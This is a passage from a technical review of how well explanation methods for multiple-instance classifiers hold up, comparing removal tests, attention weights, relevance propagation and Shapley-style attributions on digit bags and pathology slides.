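| LIME, random coalitions | 0.828 | 0.189 |
| LIME, highest-weight coalitions | 0.760 | 0.189 |
| MILLI | 0.947 | 0.190 |

Early and colleagues say this is because NDCG@n gives priority to the start of the ranking, while AOPC-R gives equal priority to all of it. In their view, MILLI orders the most important digits better than other methods do, and the less important ones just as well.

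The formula only partly supports this. Let $d_j$ be the fall in the output at the $j$-th deletion. Every later step of the test still includes that fall, so AOPC equals

$$\text{AOPC} = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{k-j}{k-1}\,d_j$$

Early falls therefore count more than late ones, but the weights decline slowly. In a bag of 30, a fall has a weight of 1 at the first deletion, 0.93 at the third and 0.52 at the fifteenth. The weights in NDCG@n decline faster, from 1 at the first position to 0.5 at the third, so moving a key digit from first to third place lowers NDCG@n far more than AOPC-R. A better order at the top should still raise AOPC-R a little, and the order of the irrelevant digits at the bottom should hardly affect it.

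A more complete explanation is that most of the methods had already reached the highest AOPC-R that the task allows. Take an ideal classifier again. Its outputs for the four classes always add up to 1, so for any one order of deletion the falls add up to zero across the classes. Random orders therefore contribute nothing to the average over classes. A perfect ranking for the correct class can have an AOPC close to 1, and perfect rankings for the other classes have an AOPC of 0, which makes an average of about 0.25. Bags of class 0 never change class, whatever the user deletes, so they add nothing. With a quarter of the bags in each class, the average cannot exceed

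$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.1875$$

The limit is slightly lower if changing the prediction takes more than one deletion. Trained classifiers are not ideal, so their limit may differ a little. Still, scores of 0.186 to 0.190 leave almost no room for one method to beat another.

This also explains how methods with an NDCG@n below 0.8 could do so well. In a bag with an 8 and no 9, the labels count the 8 as support for class 3, but deleting it hardly changes the output for that class. NDCG@n therefore gives the 8 full weight, while AOPC-R gives it almost none. Exact Shapley values for an ideal classifier would come close to the limit on AOPC-R despite their modest NDCG@n. MILLI's lead probably comes from digits like this 8.

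The same arithmetic applies to any explanation that ranks the instances identically for every class. The falls it produces cancel across the classes, so its average AOPC-R is zero even if it puts every key digit first. This is why the attention weights scored only 0.002 on the digits.

AOPC-R also depends on how confident the classifier's predictions are. On the Fox photographs, where the classifiers were only 60% accurate, the model-agnostic methods scored about 0.04, compared with 0.11 on the Tiger photographs. Early and colleagues attribute the low scores to the classifiers' poor accuracy. But AOPC-R never uses the correct labels, so inaccuracy alone cannot lower it. Perhaps the predictions on Fox were less confident and had less room to fall. A user can compare methods on one classifier with AOPC-R, but a lower score on another classifier does not mean that the explanations for that classifier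 are worse.

### Whether reduced bags are too unfamiliar

Removal tests assume that the output falls because the classifier has lost evidence. It may also fall because the classifier was not trained on inputs like the reduced one. In images, the deleted pixels need replacement values, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that the output falls partly because information is lost and partly because the remaining pixels are isolated.

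Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, removed pixels from photographs in the order given by integrated gradients and filled the gaps based on the surrounding image. The prediction score fell faster at first than with any other method they tested. After they had removed 10% of the pixels from a picture of a dog, the score was mostly gone, but the dog looked almost intact. The highest-ranked pixels were the ones the network was most sensitive to, but they did not make up the whole pattern it recognised.

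Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues reply that bags need no replacement values. This removes the largest source of unfamiliar inputs, but the size and make-up of the bag can still be unusual. On 4-MNIST-Bags, nearly all training bags had at least 26 digits. Testing a 30-digit bag takes 29 steps, 25 of which use bags with fewer than 26 digits, and AOPC gives every step the same weight. On slides, deleting the tumour first leaves something like a healthy slide, which is familiar, while deleting the healthy tissue first leaves a slide made entirely of tumour, which is probably unfamiliar.

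Results on images suggest that the reverse order is more vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) studied the *deletion* test, which removes the most important pixels first, and the *insertion* test, which starts from an empty image and adds them back. It measured how far each altered image was from the kind of data the network was trained on. Fairly familiar images contributed 80% of the deletion score, while highly unfamiliar ones contributed 80% of the insertion score. Deleting the least relevant patches first produces the same bags as insertion, in the opposite order. The SRG therefore depends partly on small bags, and a classifier that behaves oddly on them can distort it.

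Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the researcher deletes the top-ranked share of features from every example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the attributions are faithful, this model should be much less accurate than one trained after random deletions. In a companion test, KAR, the researcher keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether a new model can still learn from them.

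Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, because the new model has been trained on reduced inputs, so they no longer fall outside its training distribution. But the test takes a lot of computation. Comparing nine methods at five levels of deletion requires training 45 new models, plus five for the random comparison.

ROAR also tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose a classifier detects cancerous slides by their ink marks, and a faithful explanation highlights the ink. The researcher deletes the inked patches and trains a new classifier, which learns to recognise the tumour and is just as accurate. The correct explanation would then score badly under ROAR. The same happens when evidence is redundant. If every positive bag contains several 8s and the researcher deletes one from each, the new model learns from the others.

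Deleting instances can also add information about a bag's label. Suppose bags with a 9 are positive, and an explanation ranks digits by how much they resemble a 9. Deleting the top-ranked digits removes 9s from the positive bags and some of the 4s and 7s from the negative ones. A new model trained on the remaining digits could then learn that a bag with few 4s and 7s is probably negative, and stay accurate with no 9s left in the data.

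A compromise is to delete random instances while training the original classifier, so that its training data includes reduced bags. This takes little extra effort for a new classifier but does not help with one that already exists.

### Whether the test favours methods that remove instances

One Removed scores an instance by deleting it, and a removal test checks that score by deleting the same instance. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that removal underlies both Shapley-based explanations and their evaluation. A method could therefore do well on a removal test because it resembles the test.

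Picard and colleagues proved that the replacement value can change which explanation methods do best, even with a linear model, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the test replaces a deleted input with zero, the output changes by $w_ix_i$. Occlusion computes exactly that number, so it ranks the inputs optimally, as do integrated gradients and two other methods. If the test adds random noise instead, the expected change depends only on $w_i$, and methods based on the plain gradient rank the inputs optimally. With a deep network, the replacement value also changed how more than 15 methods ranked on the deletion test.

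Removing instances from a bag requires no replacement value, so a researcher cannot favour a method by choosing one. One Removed still resembles the test, but this does not guarantee it a good score. On the attention model for the digits, it had a lower AOPC-R than Single (0.143 against 0.164), although its NDCG@n was higher. In the bag {8, 8, 9, 9, 3}, it gives every digit a score of zero, so it ranks them in random order. On real slides, a method that traces the output back through the network and deletes nothing did about as well as Single.

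The resemblance is not necessarily a flaw. Deleting patches is a suitable method if a user wants to know what happens to a prediction when certain patches are missing. But the result is misleading if the user treats it as evidence about something else, such as which patches the network combines internally.

Optimising an explanation for the test is a more serious problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents a method that directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A high score then shows that the optimisation worked, but judging whether the explanation is good requires other evidence. The paper therefore also measures how much the attributions change under unimportant noise and when noise distorts the model's layers.

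Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found another case. DiffIG, a method for explaining images, guides its calculations with a reward trained on the same measure used to test it. In its developers' experiments, however, the method kept 96–99% of its best score with the guidance switched off. Training on the test measure therefore explains little of the good result, though it was a poor way to evaluate the method.

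### When removal measures disagree

Different removal measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose one explanation of the bag {8, 8, 9, 9, 3} highlights both 8s and another highlights an 8 and a 9. Deleting both 8s lowers the output for class 3 from 1 to 0, while deleting an 8 and a 9 leaves it at 1, so the first explanation is better by necessity. Keeping only the two 8s gives an output of 0, while keeping only an 8 and a 9 gives 1, so the second explanation is better by sufficiency.

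Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of nine measures shows similar conflicts on real networks. Their study concerns integrated gradients for photographs, so its main finding, that paths from generative models do not improve those explanations, has no direct bearing on bags. Its results on the deletion test do. *Deconvolution*, an older method, produces almost the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about:

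| Explanation | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Correlation with changes in output | Similarity of heatmaps for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.003 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Deconvolution beats the standard version of integrated gradients on the deletion test, but it comes last of the three on the insertion test, and its scores are unrelated to how much the output changes when random groups of pixels are removed. The comparison is not exact, because Kavak and Wachinger ran deconvolution on only one of their two networks and the other methods on both. Even so, an explanation can get a good deletion score without being specific to a class.

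The SRG, which subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, ranks deconvolution last. Blücher and colleagues introduced the SRG to settle such disagreements, and found that it ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of replacing pixels. Picard and colleagues tested more attribution methods and replacement values and found that the rankings still changed somewhat. This dispute matters less for bags, where instances can be deleted without being replaced. Even if the rankings were the same for every replacement value, that would not show that the SRG measures the right thing.

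Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly. A method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise researchers to use several measures and report where they disagree.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that measures of faithfulness disagree mostly because they test different claims, not because they measure the same thing badly. They analyse eight measures and sort them into three groups. Tests of *dependence*, which include AOPC, check whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the output. Tests of *retained support* check whether the highlighted features are enough, or whether the other features can change without affecting the output. Tests of *correspondence* check whether the attributions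 predict the size of each change in the output. They leave ROAR out of this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

The five-digit bag shows that a test of correspondence can detect errors in attributions that rank the digits correctly. Each key digit has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the attributions predict a fall of 0.5 after the deletion of any two of them. The actual fall is 1 for two 8s and 0 for an 8 and a 9.

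If Shanklin and colleagues are right, collecting more measures will not by itself resolve a disagreement, and the user has to decide what the explanation is for. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on ink marks needs to test that dependence with the curve that deletes the most relevant patches first. For a pathologist who will examine only the highlighted patches and needs to know whether they are enough to support the prediction, the curve that deletes the least relevant patches first is more informative. The SRG combines the two curves into one number, so a heatmap that is good for the developer and poor for the pathologist can score the same as one with the opposite strengths. Publishing both curves would let each user check the relevant one.

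## Comparison with attention and other internal signals

Some explanation methods use a classifier's weights, activations or gradients. They can trace how the network combines instances, while a model-agnostic method has to infer this from outputs. On tissue slides, how much this helps depends on the architecture. Layer-wise relevance propagation does better than Single on transformers, but Single does about as well or better on simpler attention models. Attention weights are the most widely used internal signal, but they usually do worse than both methods.

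### What an attention weight measures

An attention model computes each instance's weight from its embedding $h_i$. In the simplest version, a small network turns the embedding into a number $e_i$, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights:

$$e_i = u^\top \tanh(U h_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Training sets the vector $u$ and the matrix $U$. The exponential makes every weight positive, so a weight cannot show that an instance counts against a class. The formula does not depend on the class, so the model has one set of weights for all classes.

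The class matters only after pooling. Suppose that the final classifier is linear, as it often is, and has a weight vector $w_c$ for class $c$. Leaving out a constant, its *logit* for the class, which is the score before conversion to a probability, is

$$w_c^\top \sum_i a_i h_i = \sum_i a_i\,(w_c^\top h_i)$$

Each instance contributes its attention weight multiplied by a class score, $w_c^\top h_i$. The class score can be negative and differs between classes. An instance alone in a bag has a weight of 1, so Single recovers the class score. Attention therefore shows one factor of the contribution and Single shows the other. In this invented example, the class is cancer:

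| Patch | Attention weight | Class score (Single) | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Benign tissue that resembles cancer | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 |
| Fat | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.4, so the model predicts no cancer. An attention heatmap highlights the benign tissue and the tumour almost equally, although they have opposite effects.

Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, make the same point using benign look-alikes. They add that attention weights also don't capture interactions between patches in a non-linear classifier. Two tumour patches may together provide strong evidence even though each has only a moderate weight.

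### Models whose instance scores add up

Javed and colleagues propose changing the model so that each instance has an exact contribution. An ordinary attention model pools the weighted embeddings and then applies a classifier $\psi$. An additive model applies $\psi$ to each weighted embedding and then adds up the results:

$$\text{ordinary: } \psi\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i \psi(a_i h_i)$$

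Each term $\psi(a_i h_i)$ gives a signed score for every class, and the terms sum to the logits. If $\psi$ is linear, the two models differ only by a constant, so the change matters only for a non-linear classifier.

The change makes the model less able to represent interactions between instances. In the Adjacent Pairs task, a bag with a 2 and a 3 is positive, while a bag with two 2s or two 3s is negative. If all instances have equal weights, the additive logit for {2, 3} is the average of the logits for {2, 2} and {3, 3}, so it cannot be positive if both of those are negative. Unequal weights relax this constraint somewhat, but in tests by Hense and colleagues the model's AUC on this task was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary attention model.

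Javed and colleagues found no such loss on slides. Making the attention model additive raised its AUC on the lymph-node slides of CAMELYON16 from 0.750 to 0.846, and changed it by only 0.005 on lung and kidney cancer. They suggest that the additive constraint reduces overfitting. On CAMELYON16 they also compared heatmaps of the additive model's scores and of its attention weights with a pathologist's tumour outlines. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.42 for the additive scores and 0.36 for the attention weights.

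The additive scores are also provably proportional to Shapley values if the attention weights stay fixed when instances are missing. When an instance is actually deleted, however, the softmax redistributes its weight among the rest. Take two patches with equal weights and class scores of 4 and 0, and let $\psi$ be linear. The logit is 2 and the additive scores are 2 and 0. Deleting the second patch raises the logit to 4, because the first patch then gets all the weight. With real deletions, and an output of 0 for the empty bag, the Shapley values are therefore 3 and −1.

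### Tracing the output back to the instances

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation explain an existing model without changing its design. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity as the embeddings grow from zero to their real values, gives feature $d$ of instance $k$ the attribution

$$x_{kd}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(\alpha X)}{\partial x_{kd}}\,d\alpha$$

The instance's attribution is the sum of its features' attributions. *Gradient × input* needs less computation because it uses only the sensitivity at the real values. Both methods work on any network that provides gradients.

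Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, going backwards. If unit $j$ has relevance $r_j$ and unit $i$ in the layer before contributed $q_{ij}$ to it, then unit $i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, r_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer. For an attention model, Hense and colleagues apply the method as follows:

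1. Start with the logit of the chosen class as the total relevance.
2. Pass it back through the classifier, giving each feature of the pooled embedding a share in proportion to its contribution.
3. Divide each feature's relevance among the instances. Instance $k$ receives the fraction $a_k h_{kd} / \sum_i a_i h_{id}$ of the relevance of feature $d$.
4. Continue back through the layers that process each instance separately, as far as the stored patch embeddings.
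5. Add up the relevance of each instance's features.

In the three-patch example, the method starts with −0.4 and ends with 1.6, −2.0 and 0, the exact contributions.

Step 3 treats the attention weights as constants, although the network computed them from the same embeddings. This makes pooling a weighted sum, which is easy to divide. In a transformer, the same rule applies in every attention layer, so relevance that one patch gained from another can flow back to its source. But the rule doesn't account for how an instance changes the weights of the others. In the two-patch example, relevance propagation gives 2 and 0, which doesn't capture the second patch's diluting effect.

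The method also needs a suitable rule for each type of layer. For Mamba layers, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues treat several other input-dependent quantities as constants.

### Removal tests on four slide datasets

Hense and colleagues compared these methods on four classification tasks. Two were finding metastases in the 400 slides of CAMELYON16 and distinguishing two types of lung cancer in 1,041 slides. The other two were predicting human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in 433 head and neck tumours, 43 of them positive, and a mutation of the TP53 gene in 529 lung tumours. Slides averaged about 10,500 patches.

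They deleted the most relevant patches first and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, so lower is better. They included only correctly classified slides. The first number in each cell is for an attention model and the second is for a transformer:

| Explanation | Metastasis | Lung cancer type | HPV | TP53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.94 |
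| Attention | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Single | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.99 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.24 |

Relevance propagation had the lowest average in all eight cases, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant. The size of the lead varied a lot. For TP53, it was only 0.03 over Single on the attention model, but on the transformer, relevance propagation scored 0.24, compared with 0.64 for attention and 0.73 for Single.

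Single's poor result on the transformer cannot be due to the mutation alone, since Single did well on the attention model for the same mutation. Single measures a patch's class score, and in an attention model other patches change only the patch's weight, not that score. In a transformer, each patch's embedding also includes information from other patches, so showing a patch alone removes any evidence that depends on the combination. This matters less for metastases, where one tumour patch can be enough to decide the label.

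Unfamiliar bags are another possible cause, since Hense and colleagues trained the models on samples of 2,048 patches per slide.

Methods that query larger coalitions might have captured these combinations, but Hense and colleagues ruled them out because they require too much computation. MILLI's computation grows with the square of the bag size, which makes it impractical for 10,500 patches. The results therefore show that an internal method can beat Single, but not that it beats every method that queries the model. These comparisons did not include MILLI or KernelSHAP applied to a few hundred regions instead of single patches.

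### The 2026 benchmark

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues extended the comparison to ten datasets. They kept the four classification tasks and added two regression tasks on breast cancer slides, predicting the activity of the gene AURKA and the score for homologous recombination deficiency. The other four datasets were for predicting survival time in breast, kidney, brain and colorectal cancer. They trained attention, transformer and Mamba models on each dataset, using patch embeddings from two large pathology networks, UNI2 and Virchow2, which gave 60 settings in total.

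They tested six explanation methods: attention, Single, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, gradient × input and squared gradients. For every test slide, they ranked these methods and a random baseline from 1 to 7 by symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which combines deletion in both orders. Across all settings, the average rank was 1.8 for Single, 2.1 for relevance propagation and 2.8 for integrated gradients. The other three methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9.

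Attention and the random baseline were in the weaker of the two groups. Differences within each group were usually smaller than the gap between the groups, which was large in nearly every setting. The exceptions were two CAMELYON16 settings, one with an attention model and one with a Mamba model, where attention and integrated gradients did not differ significantly.

The order of the leading methods depended on the model and the task:

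| Setting | Result among the leading methods |
|---|---|
| Attention models | Single ranked best |
| Mamba models | Single best, by a moderate to large margin |
| Transformers | relevance propagation best, by a moderate to large margin |
| Classification | Single and relevance propagation about equal, integrated gradients worse |
| Regression | Single best, by a moderate to large margin |
| Survival | Single best, by a small margin over relevance propagation |

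Single did best on the Mamba models, even though Mamba layers also mix information between patches. This complicates the explanation that Single fails whenever a model does such mixing. The Mamba models may have relied little on combinations of patches, or the constants in the propagation rules may have made relevance propagation less accurate. The benchmark does not distinguish between these possibilities.

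Relevance propagation beat Single on transformers in both the 2024 and 2026 studies. On attention models, relevance propagation won all four comparisons in 2024, but Single ranked best in 2026. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this difference. The 2024 study covered only classification, where the two methods were about equal in 2026. Single's advantage in 2026 came from regression and survival, which made up six of the ten datasets.

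The measure also changed. The 2024 test deleted patches only from most to least relevant, while SRG also uses the reverse order. Near the end of the reverse order, only small bags of top-ranked patches remain. Single may have an advantage there because it ranks patches by how the model responds to very small bags. Separate results for the two orders would show whether it does.

The results for integrated gradients changed even more. On the 2024 transformers it was close to random on two tasks and worse than random on TP53, yet in 2026 it was among the three leading methods. The two studies used different patch embeddings and perhaps different transformer designs, but the cause of the change is unknown. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend relevance propagation for transformers and Single for attention and Mamba models, and advise users to test several methods on their own model. Such testing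 seems more reliable than any fixed ranking, given how much the results changed between two studies by largely the same researchers.

### Heatmaps against measured gene activity

Removal tests do not show whether the highlighted tissue has the property that the model predicts. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues checked this on four breast cancer slides for which the activity of individual genes had been measured patch by patch. They cut the slides into regions of up to 10 × 10 patches and trained transformers to predict a gene's total activity in each region, without giving them the measurements for single patches.

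For the gene FASN, the heatmaps from Single, relevance propagation and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity on three of the four slides. On the fourth, Single and integrated gradients had moderate correlations, but relevance propagation did not. For ERBB2, correlations ranged from about 0.15 on one slide to 0.64 on another. Attention had lower correlations for both genes.

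The label here is a sum over patches, so a correct model doesn't need to use combinations of patches. This suits Single and may explain why it did well even on a transformer. The experiment used only four slides and two genes, so it is more a demonstration than a ranking of methods.

In a second demonstration, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used relevance propagation to look for different strategies within one HPV model. They took the top 10% of patches on each infected slide, counted the cells of each type and grouped the slides by these counts. In one group, the model relied on immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of infection. In another, it relied on immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide in that group came from the tonsil. The model may have learned to recognise the tonsil, where HPV-related tumours are common, instead of the infection. A heatmap can suggest this, but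 researchers would have to change the slides to confirm it.

### Testing heatmaps by editing slides

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIPPO, a method that removes patches from a slide or adds patches from another one. It can remove tissue that a pathologist has outlined or tissue that attention highlights. It can also search for influential patches by repeatedly removing the one with the largest effect.

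In one test, a blue square was added to every cancer-free slide in CAMELYON16 to imitate a pathologist's pen mark. An attention model trained on the altered slides classified every test slide correctly. On slides with cancer, its attention highlighted the tumour, which would have reassured a pathologist, but removing the tumour did not change the predictions. The model was recognising cancer by the absence of a blue square. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so they always highlight something, even when the prediction depends on what is missing from the slide.

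Attention was also misleading in models that predict survival. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took slides with a high predicted risk and removed the 1% of patches with the most attention. The predicted risk should have fallen if those patches were the reason for it, but it rose in 45% of 67 melanoma slides and 40% of 256 breast cancer slides. In those slides, the high-attention patches had been lowering the predicted risk, whereas a reader would assume they raised it.

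A third test used 38 brain tumour slides on which a model had missed a mutation of the gene IDH. Removing the 20% of patches that HIPPO's search selected corrected 76% of these mistakes, whereas removing the 20% with the most attention corrected 16%. The two selections overlapped by a median of 70%. On one slide they overlapped by 89%, yet removing HIPPO's selection raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the patches with the most attention raised it only to 0.30.

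This comparison favours HIPPO because HIPPO searches for patches whose removal raises the prediction, and the test measures that rise. Attention weights don't distinguish patches that support the mutation from those that count against it, so the attention-based selection includes both, and removing the supporting patches lowers the prediction. The large overlap suggests that attention selected much of the influential tissue without separating the two kinds. Relevance propagation separates them, so it would have been a stronger competitor.

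Editing can also show what a model uses outside the labelled key instances. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed all the outlined tumour from the 49 CAMELYON16 test slides with metastases. A model using UNI embeddings, which had classified every original test slide correctly, still predicted cancer in 27% of the edited slides. Removing a further margin of about a millimetre around the tumours reduced this to 12%, so the model had apparently learned to use nearby tissue as well.

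### When attention is good enough

Attention does best when a task has one positive class and little evidence against it. Most of the influential instances then push the prediction in the same direction, so it matters less that attention weights don't show which class an instance affects or whether it counts for or against that class. Metastasis detection is close to this case. On the 2024 attention model for CAMELYON16, attention scored 0.65 in the removal test, close to 0.61 for Single and 0.62 for integrated gradients. Chraki and colleagues trained an attention model on the same slides, and it also ranked tumour patches very well. Javed and colleagues report a much lower 0.36, but it came from a less accurate model with older patch embeddings, so attention itself is not always the cause of poor localisation.

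Attention can also be useful on harder tasks. For TP53 on the 2024 transformer, it was more faithful than Single. It needs no extra calls to the model, so it is a quick way to generate hypotheses. In one case from Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, a model missed a metastasis and its attention was mostly on fat. Removing the fat corrected the prediction, confirming that the fat was the problem. Adding the same fat to 48 other slides with metastases made five models each miss between one and five more of them.

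Training can also make attention more faithful, but only in a new classifier. *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (Chraki et al., 2026) describes a model whose confidence falls more than a standard attention model's when the patches with the most attention are removed.

Attention that localises well on lymph nodes may not do so on other images. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) tested attention on brain scans with each slice labelled for bleeding. It compared three attention-based models with a rule that ignores the image and gives the most weight to slices near the middle of the scan. None of the models identified the slices with bleeding better than this rule. A radiologist therefore could not use the attention weights to find the bleeding,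 whether or not the weights show which slices the models used.

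## Interactions that one score per instance cannot show

The methods described so far, whether they use the classifier's internals or only query it, give each instance one score. A prediction can also depend on how instances combine, and classifiers that combine them differently can produce the same scores. To show the difference, an explanation has to describe groups of instances as well as single ones.

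### Measuring an interaction

For a chosen class, let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output for the coalition $S$. The interaction between two instances $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

This is the joint effect of the two instances minus the sum of their separate effects, all measured from the empty bag. It takes four calls to the classifier. For the bag {8, 9} and an ideal classifier for 4-MNIST-Bags, it works out as follows:

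| Class explained | Empty bag | 8 alone | 9 alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Class 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

For class 3, the interaction is +1 because neither digit has any effect alone. For class 1, it is −1 because the 9 cancels the 8's support. Redundancy also gives −1: in the bag {8, 8}, either 8 is enough for class 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0. The separate effects are needed to distinguish the two cases that give −1. Each 8 in {8, 8} supports class 1 on its own, whereas the 9 in {8, 9} has no effect on its own.

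In a larger bag, the interaction depends on which other instances are present. For class 3 in the bag {8, 8, 9, 9, 3}, an 8 and a 9 have an interaction of +1 when the coalition contains no other digits. If the coalition already contains the other 8, the same formula gives 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the 9 and that other 8 are enough for class 3.

### Different classifiers with the same scores

Five simple classifiers for the bag {8, 9} show what Shapley values leave out. Each row gives the classifier's output for the four coalitions:

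| Classifier | Empty bag | 8 alone | 9 alone | Both | Shapley value of each digit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both digits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Adds half a point for each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Needs either digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Needs exactly one of them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three classifiers have the same Shapley values, but deleting the 9 lowers their outputs by 1, 1/2 and 0. A user who sees two scores of 1/2 cannot tell which of these will happen.

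Deleting either digit raises the output of the classifier that needs exactly one digit from 0 to 1, yet both digits get a Shapley value of 0, as they would from a classifier that ignores them. One Removed gave zeros in the five-digit bag because it did not test the coalitions in which a digit mattered. The Shapley values already use every coalition, so more sampling would not help.

For two instances, a little algebra shows where the information goes:

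$$\phi_a = v(\{a\}) - v(\emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(a,b)$$

Each instance's score is its separate effect plus half of the interaction. In the "exactly one" classifier, each instance has a separate effect of 1 and the interaction is −2, so both instances score 0.

In a bag of two, Combined gives the same values if the user subtracts the empty bag's output from Single. Reporting its two halves separately would be more informative, because One Removed minus the corrected Single score is exactly the interaction. In a larger bag, this difference measures how an instance interacts with all the others as a block. A non-zero difference reveals an interaction without further classifier calls, but an interaction can also exist when the difference is zero. In the bag {8, 8, 9, 9, 3}, for example, the difference is zero for every digit when the user explains class 3.

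### What a linear surrogate does with interactions

A linear surrogate fitted to coalitions has no terms for pairs of instances, so its own interactions are always zero. Early and colleagues nevertheless describe such a surrogate as one that "accounts for the instance interactions in the original bag". When fitted with equal weights to the four outputs of the classifier that needs both digits, the surrogate has a constant of −0.25 and a coefficient of 0.5 for each digit. It predicts 0.25 for an 8 alone, where the classifier gives 0, and 0.75 for both digits, where the classifier gives 1. It explains two thirds of the variance in the outputs. For the "exactly one" classifier, both coefficients are zero and the surrogate explains none of the variance.

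The claim is therefore true in a limited sense. The regression averages interactions into the scores, so an 8 gets credit if some of the sampled coalitions also contain a 9. This can improve a ranking and probably helped MILLI on the digits. But the surrogate does not represent the interaction, and nobody can recover it from the coefficients. Reporting the surrogate's error would warn users that the scores leave something out, but would not show which instances interact.

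### The impossibility theorem

A broader limit applies even without interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attributions reveal how a model responds when one feature changes slightly. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether a classifier responds to a watermark. The theorem has four premises:

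- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.
- *Room to vary*: the feature can take a continuous range of values, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.
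- *A rich class of models*: the model could follow any of the behaviours in question inside that small range and a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Given these properties, for any behaviour within the small range and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as the feature's attribution. The attribution alone therefore cannot rule out any local behaviour. If a user judges from the attributions whether the output rises or falls with a feature, their worst-case success rates on rising and falling models add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves. A user who always recognises rising models, for example, will always misjudge some falling model.

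Even in a model with one feature, the sign of the attribution may not show whether the output rises or falls with that feature near the instance. Suppose a model that uses only income gives a loan applicant an output of 0.6, and the output rises with income near the applicant's own. By completeness, income's attribution is 0.6 minus the average output over the baseline. The attribution is +0.2 if that average is 0.4, but −0.2 if much higher outputs at distant incomes bring the average to 0.8. A small raise would change the applicant's output by the same amount in both cases. By linearity, the same problem occurs in models that add further terms for other features. Scoring pairs of features would not solve it, because these models have no interactions.

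Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that Shapley values can mislead even when a model is less awkward than the worst case. They prove that for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope in at least a quarter of cases on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

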